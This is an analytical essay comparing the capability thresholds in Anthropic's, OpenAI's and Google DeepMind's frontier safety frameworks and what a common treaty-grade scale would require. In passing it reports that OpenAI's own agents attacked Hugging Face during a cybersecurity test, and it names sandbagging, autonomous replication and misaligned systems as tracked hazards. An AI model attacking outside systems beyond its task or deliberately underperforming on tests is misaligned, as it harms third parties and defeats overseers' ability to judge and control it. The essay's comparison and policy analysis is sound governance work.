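# Harmonizing AI developers' capability levels into a common international scale

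## What capability levels are and what a common scale would need

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish policies on which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do when a model has them. These policies are called frontier frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve define capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, described in the framework, that triggers extra safeguards or limits once a model has it.

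Three of these schemes matter most here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, pairs each threshold with the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of 15 April 2025, uses two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each of which marks the point in one risk area where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

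The three companies wrote their schemes separately, so a minister who learns that one company's model is "High" and that another's has reached a CCL cannot tell from the grades which model is more dangerous, or whether the two companies ran similar tests. A common international scale would have to make both clear, and a scale used in a treaty would have to do so for governments that trust neither the companies nor each other.

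### Grading by ability, and the if-then rule

Developers could grade models by something other than ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the frontier developers' industry association, compares the main options. Computing power used in training is easy to measure, but better algorithms now let developers build risky systems with less of it, so it works at best as a first filter. A limit on risk itself, meaning the probability of a given amount of harm, is the most direct option. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has no comparable accident history from which to estimate such numbers. Ability is a compromise between the two. Developers can test what a model can do long before anyone can estimate how many people it will hurt, though the Forum concedes that ability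 alone leaves out how people will use the model after release.

Developers set thresholds before any model reaches them because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, described the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not exist when it is written but could emerge quickly.

A threshold works as an if-then rule. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y. At OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, for example, X is giving a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. Y is a set of security controls, plus protections against misuse that must be in place before OpenAI releases the model to outsiders. At the Critical level, X is either enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous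 new threat or completing the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. The High safeguards mainly constrain release, but at Critical OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Someone also has to decide whether the model can do X, and on what evidence. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

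These rules affect what companies do. In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it paused a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, reporting that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unreported flaws and turn them into working attacks on many strongly defended systems without human direction.

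### Four things that "harmonizing" can mean

People who call for harmonized thresholds may be asking for different things. For example, two invented developers, Larch and Merrow, both have models that can break into computer networks. Larch's "Elevated" level is for a model that helps an amateur break into a hospital's network, while Merrow's "Red" level is for a model that breaks into one on its own.

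Developers could easily agree on shared labels, but this may leave the public worse informed than before. Suppose two developers, Larch and Merrow, both adopt the label "Level 2". Larch still uses it for a model that can help an amateur, and Merrow for one that can carry out an attack without a person, but anyone who sees the same label will assume the same danger.

With shared definitions, both companies describe Level 2 as a model that, without human help, takes control of a hospital-sized network with ordinary defences. Larch then gives its model ten attempts and no hacking tools, while Merrow gives its model a hundred attempts and a full toolkit. Even if the two models were identical, Merrow's could reach Level 2 and Larch's could miss it. Such differences are plausible. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported that some of its tests had lacked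 basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer (Anthropic, 2026).

A shared way of measuring removes that gap. Larch and Merrow now use the same cyber range (a simulated computer network that the model tries to attack), number of attempts, tools and pass mark, and their grades agree. But Larch still sells its Level 2 model to anyone with an account and watches for abuse, while Merrow sells only to hospitals' security teams.

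Shared consequences remove this last difference. Both developers must not release a Level 2 model to the general public until an outside assessor has accepted the safeguards.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use "harmonizing" to mean combining shared definitions with shared measurement. They propose a common floor, a minimum threshold that all developers accept and measure by the same procedure. Larch could set its own trigger lower, say at the network of a dental practice, and still comply. They think that outsiders could compare and audit companies against such a floor now, and that enforcement could wait until an oversight body with audit powers exists. That order is sensible for researchers, but a treaty would also need to set out the obligations that states are signing up to, because a grade alone does not constrain anyone.

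### Why the companies say it matters

One company's safeguards protect the public only as far as its rivals' do, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, since the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anterola and colleagues collect similar statements from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its framework would reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organizations offered similar protection. OpenAI is less direct. It takes account of "marginal risk", the risk that its model adds to what other actors' models already make possible. Its safeguards therefore depend on what rivals do, but it does not quite ask rivals to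 match them.

A common scale would help because companies' promises increasingly depend on facts about their competitors that they have no good way to establish. In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. If every company used its own levels and tests, it is hard to see how Anthropic could ever be confident that it does. A common scale would also lower the cost of security. Anthropic suggests that developers who are all bound by a credible safety regime would not need to protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from one another.

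The argument is also convenient for the companies that make it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its main justification was the collective action problem, though it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Companies can use the same reasoning to support a common minimum standard or to excuse a lower one of their own, and which they do in practice depends a good deal on whether a common standard is on offer.

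### The case against settling early

Standardizing capability levels early may lock in a bad definition, and Anthropic's record supports this concern. Its 2023 policy treated autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first described, required stronger safeguards. A treaty that copied the 2023 wording would have bound every developer to a rule that Anthropic dropped after thirteen months.

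The threshold for automated AI research has changed even faster. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI has revised its framework too, removing persuasion in April 2025. In August 2026 it said that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely date from 2023.

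In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for each next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be highly capable at hacking but well below the threshold in biology. If Anthropic is right, a common scale would have to grade each hazard separately, because a single number for a whole model would be misleading.

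The worry about early standardization does not apply equally to every hazard. Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons has kept its core wording, about significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, from version 2.2 (May 2025) through version 3.4, although the company narrowed the weapons to chemical and biological ones and added that they must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A definition that has survived several rewrites is a much safer candidate for a treaty than one its developer has adjusted twice in five months. Leaving revision to companies also makes changes harder to judge. When a company rewrites a threshold just as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the company has learned something or loosened its standard, even if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic does. The worry seems to be a good reason to start with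 the stable definitions and include a way to change them, but it is a weaker reason to wait until every definition has settled.

### Six tests for a treaty-grade scale

A scale that states could write into a treaty has to do more than a scale that companies use for their own planning. It should pass six tests.

1. Outsiders can check it. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so a third party cannot verify a grade. Under version 3.4 Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

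2. Two assessors reach the same grade. Phrases such as "significantly help" leave room for honest disagreement. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions.

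3. It stays meaningful as models improve. Much depends on the baseline, the situation without the model, against which assessors measure its effect. If the baseline is whatever rival models already offer, each new model adds only a little and may never trip the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by comparing novices with the tools of 2021, at the price of a comparison that becomes more hypothetical every year. A scale also needs room at the top. OpenAI has no level above Critical, and after Astra it gave the same grade to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to vetted customers on 5 November 2026, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. The label cannot show whether the later model is more dangerous.

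4. It can be amended. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, each needing only its own board's approval. Governments cannot renegotiate at that speed, but a scale that they could never revise would soon describe models that nobody builds any more.

5. Each tier carries a stated obligation. OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level is blunt enough for an outsider to notice a breach. Anthropic has moved the other way. It found lists of required controls for future levels "overly rigid" and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. This leaves room for better safeguards, but it is much harder for another government to say when a company has fallen short.

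6. States whose companies did not write it can accept it. Of the twelve companies on METR's list, nine are American or, like Google DeepMind, belong to an American parent. The others are South Korean, Emirati and Canadian, and none is Chinese. Even the vocabulary has a nationality: OpenAI measures biological danger against a category of the US Centers for Disease Control, and Anthropic describes security by the levels of RAND, an American research institute.

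Some of these requirements conflict. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark is the easiest way to get two assessors to agree, but it is also the part of a scale that new models outgrow first. Anthropic began with tests specified in advance but dropped them in October 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

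## How the three frameworks are built

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its policy, Google DeepMind published four, and OpenAI published two. All three companies changed the design of their schemes as well as the wording, so a label such as "High" or "ASL-3" can mean different things in different versions.

### Anthropic: from numbered levels to arguments

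Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots available at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that had some ability to act on their own. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4 and above. Each level described a class of model and the safeguards it needed, so each model had a single overall rating.

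Version 2.0, in October 2024, split these two meanings. Anthropic introduced "Capability Thresholds" and "Required Safeguards", and "ASL" came to mean only a package of safeguards. Anthropic could then add protection for a specific ability without raising all safeguards at once for a broad class of model. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the ASL-3 package consisted of a security standard against theft of the model's weights and a deployment standard against misuse by its users. A threshold could require one standard without the other. The ability to help with known weapons required both. The ability to automate a junior AI researcher's work required the security standard, plus a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own.

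In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced the levels for future models with a table of thresholds. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four rows: help with known chemical and biological weapons, development of new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

Anthropic's plans for itself can fall well short of what it recommends to the industry. If a model could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this would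 probably require roughly SL4 security, the fourth of five levels that RAND uses to rank organizations by the attackers they can withstand. SL1 is enough to stop amateurs, and SL4 should withstand most operations by leading state hacking groups.

The table lists measures such as SL4 only as things that the argument "will likely require", consistent with Anthropic's rejection of fixed lists of controls. Anthropic concedes that under this approach one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its preferred remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. If countries regulate separately, Anthropic wants them to harmonize their standards of evidence. Harmonizing those standards is different from building a common scale of abilities, since two countries could share every threshold and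 still disagree about whether a developer had made its case.

Many of the requirements in version 3.4 also follow a schedule rather than thresholds. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must produce an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision, and the board normally hears about it afterwards.

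Anthropic calls a model that crosses the automated-research threshold "highly capable", and both its duty to seek outside review and its promises about competitors depend on that term. Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways, only the first of which describes models. Either its models become able to replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, or is expected by Anthropic to double, for reasons that plausibly include automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic reported having met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. The two statements are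 compatible, but they leave it unclear whether any existing model now counts as highly capable, and version 3.4 has no rule for that case.

Any outside review also works within limits that Anthropic sets. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of the report and kept the right to redact non-public information from the published review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the review's findings depended on it.

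### What the label ASL-3 still does

In an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic explains that it still uses ASLs to refer to the safeguards it maintains for existing models, but no longer to define what future models will need. ASL-3 therefore names a set of protections already in place, including classifiers (automated filters that check what users ask and what the model answers), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security measures. Anthropic promises to keep these protections or replace them with equally robust ones, and adds that "specifics may change".

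Anthropic has changed its ASL-3 safeguards before. In October 2024, it replaced detailed requirements with more general outcomes that the safeguards should achieve. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees with bad intentions, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that employees with access to the weights do little to affect this. The argument is reasonable, but the change still weakened ASL-3 in one respect just before its first use, and the name stayed the same.

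There is also no longer a defined step above it. No threshold in version 3.4 leads to "ASL-4", so if a government made that label the alarm in a treaty, Anthropic's models could cross all four thresholds in the table without setting it off.

### OpenAI: from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, of 18 December 2023, graded models in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. Each category had the same four levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and a model's overall grade was the highest of its four grades. OpenAI graded each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the overall grade with safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that grade was High or below. For example, OpenAI could release a model that was graded High in cybersecurity before safeguards if refusals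 and monitoring lowered its overall grade to Medium.

Version 2 (April 2025) removed the Low and Medium levels, the overall grade, and the second round of grading. OpenAI now grades only what the model can do, and judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. High means roughly that the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical that it could create new ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

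As a result, OpenAI's own scales do not match each other. A model that OpenAI rated "Medium" in 2024 has no grade under version 2, and "High" used to describe models both with and without their safeguards. Losing Medium probably matters less for safety than for what outsiders can learn. Few obligations came with the rating, but it showed outsiders that a model was approaching High. Version 2 does not distinguish a model just short of High from one nowhere near it.

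OpenAI also changed its list of hazards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a hazard must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify as a "Tracked Category". The three hazards that OpenAI still grades qualify. OpenAI put others, including autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), on a list of "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical level and for which it is still developing tests.

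OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether because it prefers to address the risk through other policies. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but objects that no response from society could handle persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI defined in 2023. The author thinks the purpose of such a framework is to track risks well before they become problems. That seems right to me, but it doesn't address OpenAI's criterion that a hazard be measurable.

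*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the framework's two versions, praises the new version for linking tests to safeguards more clearly and paying more attention to misaligned models inside the company. It still concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework again. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), eleven days after the first public warning about Astra. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) links the rewrite to Astra and to a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. Version 2 was poorly suited to such an event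 because its High safeguards mostly apply at release, and these agents were still inside the company. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OpenAI linked to the 2025 framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and it still used the Critical grade for GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, may indicate the direction of the rewrite. It is organized by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A separate document for regulators, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, is still based on the Preparedness Framework. The framework in force is therefore nineteen months old, and OpenAI considers it due for replacement.

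### Google DeepMind: one critical point per danger

For the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind worked backwards from harm. For each area, it asked how a model might contribute to severe harm and what minimum ability the model would need to do so. It called that minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The first version had seven CCLs across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It also listed security and deployment measures of increasing strength, but the company did not yet assign particular measures to particular CCLs.

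It did so for security in version 2.0 (February 2025), using RAND's levels. Version 3.0 (September 2025) recommends SL2 for models that reach the CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of a Google AI research team. The research levels call for more security even though a stolen model that helps build a biological weapon sounds at least as dangerous as one that writes research code. This may be because filters on Google's own service protect against misuse by customers, whereas a thief with a research-automating model could use it to build further dangerous models.

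Version 3.0 requires a governance body within the company to accept a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before general release of a model that has reached a CCL. For the research CCLs, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal use. It added harmful manipulation to its list five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion, which is nearly the same hazard. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, keeps the CCL as the basic unit.

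### The three schemes side by side

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grade describes | Abilities, how heavily people rely on a system, or the pace of AI progress; ASLs describe safeguards only | What a model can do, before safeguards | What a model can do, before safeguards |
| Number of tiers | No shared ladder; two thresholds for weapons, one each for misalignment and automated research | Two: High and Critical | One CCL for each type of misuse, two for AI research |
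| Separate scale for each hazard? | Yes | Separate definitions, same two labels | Yes |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| What a tier triggers, and when | The company's planned safeguards; for automated research, also possible outside review and promises about competitors, which can delay development | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Recommended security once a model reaches a CCL; safety case before general release and, for research CCLs, before large-scale internal use |
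| If a rival ships without safeguards | Company plans stand; promises to delay may not apply | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions | Adoption of the framework may depend on what others do |

### Why the numbers cannot be lined up

Anthropic's ASL-3 now describes the safeguards Anthropic applies to a model, whereas OpenAI's High describes what a model can do, so the two are not equivalent levels. High was the third level in OpenAI's 2023 scheme, and the two terms once played similar roles. OpenAI's closest equivalent to ASL-3 is the set of safeguards that goes with High, which OpenAI does not number.

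The companies also start counting in different places. Google DeepMind counts only dangerous levels, so its first CCL in each area is "level 1". Anthropic gave the numbers 1 and 2 to models that it considered safe enough for ordinary protections, so serious danger began at 3. Matching the levels by number would therefore make a model at Google's level 1 look harmless.

Anthropic's numbers for capability thresholds and security levels did not match. Under version 2.2, the threshold for automating a junior researcher was called AI R&D-4 but required ASL-3 security.

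A deeper difference is that some grades have no counterpart in another framework. Anthropic's table has no row for cybersecurity, the category in which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. An Anthropic model with the same hacking skills would not cross any threshold because of them, although Anthropic could still test for those skills and restrict them. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much an organization relies on the system and what it lets the system access. The same model could cross that threshold at a company that uses it to run its research, but not at one that uses it to answer customers' emails. OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade the model's abilities, so their main tiers don't account for these factors.

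Security is the exception, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share a scale, RAND's security levels. Both recommend SL4 for a model that automates AI research. Anthropic, however, lists SL4 among its recommendations for the industry, while its own plan at that threshold is to pursue ambitious security research projects and to record and monitor all critical AI development.

### What happens when a rival ships without safeguards

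Each company has kept some flexibility in case its competitors are less careful. OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 announcement, is the most explicit. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

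Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In its 2025 text, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything. Anthropic may also appeal to marginal risk, as OpenAI does. When that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve, and Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when it considers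 the absolute risk significant.

Together, these clauses could leave the public with less protection even if each company complies with its own policy. Suppose a fourth company releases a model that is excellent at hacking and has almost no safeguards. OpenAI confirms that the landscape has changed and relaxes some of its cyber protections, but keeps them stronger than the fourth company's. Google DeepMind then has one more reason to doubt that the industry is adopting similar protocols. If Anthropic was relying on its promise to match rivals who all have strong safeguards, the condition for that promise is no longer met.

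Of the three, OpenAI's conditions do the most to slow this down, because an adjustment would at least be public. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the rival's system was "high-risk" and whether its safeguards were "comparable". OpenAI would have to grade the rival's model on its own scale, probably without the rival's internal test results. An independent grade for both models would help most here.

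### What constant revision means for a fixed scale

Six of Anthropic's eight revisions to its first policy changed at least one threshold. The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, before the three changes of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

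A grade without a version number is therefore close to useless for comparing companies. A treaty that copies a company's definition risks keeping it after the company has dropped it, and a treaty that refers to the company's current policy lets the company's board change the treaty's meaning by a vote. A common floor like the one Anterola and colleagues propose would avoid both problems, since each company could keep its internal triggers and also report against the shared definitions. Running two sets of assessments would be a real burden for companies, but their internal revisions would no longer change the shared scale.

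The shared scale would still need revising. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) came out sixteen months after the first version, and OpenAI announced another rewrite sixteen months after that. OpenAI has revised its framework less often than the other two companies, and as a result it was rewriting its rules while a model was already crossing them. Anthropic revises its framework more often, but it publishes a changelog and marked-up copies of most versions, so outsiders can trace what changed and when. If OpenAI's pace is any guide, a treaty body that reviewed its definitions every five years would see its thresholds go out of date three times between reviews.

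## The definitions compared, hazard by hazard

The companies' frequent revisions would matter less to a shared scale if their definitions covered the same dangers. The definitions nearly match for some hazards, but the companies disagree about whether others belong in a framework.

A definition of dangerous help has four parts: whom the model helps, what it helps them do, the baseline for comparison, and how much damage follows. "Helps amateurs make poison gas" specifies only the first two. Two companies could both adopt that definition and still disagree about most models if one compares an amateur using the model with someone who has a good library, and the other with someone who already has a rival's chatbot.

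The current texts are Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, contains a second set of definitions that do not always match those in the Preparedness Framework.

### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | To do what | Baseline | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
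| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons | Not stated | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI, High | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost (the framework's general definition of severe harm) |
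| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause harm in "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Design, produce and spread a new weapon | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat with no human involved | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |

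The definitions are nearly the same for known weapons. If a model could coach a biology graduate through making a known pathogen that she could not have made using only textbooks and a search engine, it would meet both Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons and OpenAI's High level. It would also meet Google DeepMind's level if she had limited resources and people like her were likely enough to cause severe harm.

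Two small differences remain. The first is that Google DeepMind classifies people by resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI classify them by training. Most lone attackers are short of both, so this will rarely matter. But a trained virologist with little money is a "low to medium resourced" actor and not a novice, so a model that helped only such people could reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching OpenAI's High. The second is that Anthropic requires the model to help with both obtaining and deploying the weapon, whereas OpenAI's High requires only help with creating it.

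The baselines describe almost the same person today, but they will diverge, because someone without generative AI in 2030 will have nine more years of published science to draw on than OpenAI's novice with the tools of 2021.

The definitions are least precise about the scale of damage. OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers, while Google DeepMind's level refers only to a "severe scale". Anthropic writes of "catastrophic damages", and elsewhere in its policy explains catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Under that explanation, a nerve gas attack that killed three thousand people would be severe for OpenAI but well short of catastrophic for Anthropic. A broader reading of "catastrophic" seems more natural for weapons that people with basic training could make, but a treaty would have to specify which reading applies.

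Even OpenAI's own frameworks differ in the size of harm they cover. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's biology wording for High and Critical almost exactly, as Tiers 2 and 3. But it covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, close to the figures in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

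Scope also differs a little. Google DeepMind's level includes radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI lists them among its Research Categories and explains, in its document for regulators, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also prioritizes its biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemistry. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore be wrongly rated below High.

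The definitions differ for new weapons. In version 2.2, Anthropic's upper threshold concerned substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", as METR quotes it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It now describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and depends on whether the model can replace a specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist in the world.

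OpenAI's Critical level overlaps with this only in part, as three invented models show.

- The first model lets such a team do without the specialist. It meets Anthropic's threshold and probably OpenAI's, although OpenAI does not say whether its "expert" may have a team and millions of dollars.
- The second controls an automated laboratory and makes a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help. OpenAI would have to call it Critical and halt further development. For Anthropic the weapon is not new, so only the threshold for non-novel weapons applies, and there the company plans to maintain or improve the protections it already has.
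- The third helps a world-leading specialist invent something she could not have invented alone. That is Critical at OpenAI, but it arguably does not meet Anthropic's threshold, because the scarce expertise was hers to begin with.

Google DeepMind does not define an upper level. A model that helped only a well-funded laboratory could not reach the company's uplift level, however dangerous the result.

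In an April 2026 update to its post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added Tracked Capability Levels, which capture significant risks that appear at a lower level of ability than a CCL. The one for weapons covers a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has nothing comparable. Tier 1 in its document for regulators sits below High, but it includes models that offer "minimal advantage" over a search engine, so being in Tier 1 cannot show that a model is getting close to High.

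### Cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal.

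Google DeepMind defines a single cyber level, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's levels as capability-based, meaning they depend on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, meaning they depend on the harm that would follow. They point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

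OpenAI's testers can establish in a laboratory whether a model can break into the network of a typical mid-sized company on its own. If it can, OpenAI rates it High. Placing the same model on Google DeepMind's scale also requires estimating how many criminals would use it, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. If companies first used the model to find and fix their own security flaws, expected harm might hardly rise. Google DeepMind gives such automated defence as a reason for recommending only moderate security at this level.

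The opposite mismatch could occur if a model that could not run an attack alone made thousands of ordinary criminals somewhat better at high-impact attacks. This might raise expected harm to a severe scale without removing any bottleneck.

An outcome threshold is closer to what governments care about. But a model's grade could then change even if the model didn't, because attackers gave up or defenders fell behind. Two honest assessors could also make very different guesses about what criminals would do. A capability threshold is much easier for a treaty inspector to check.

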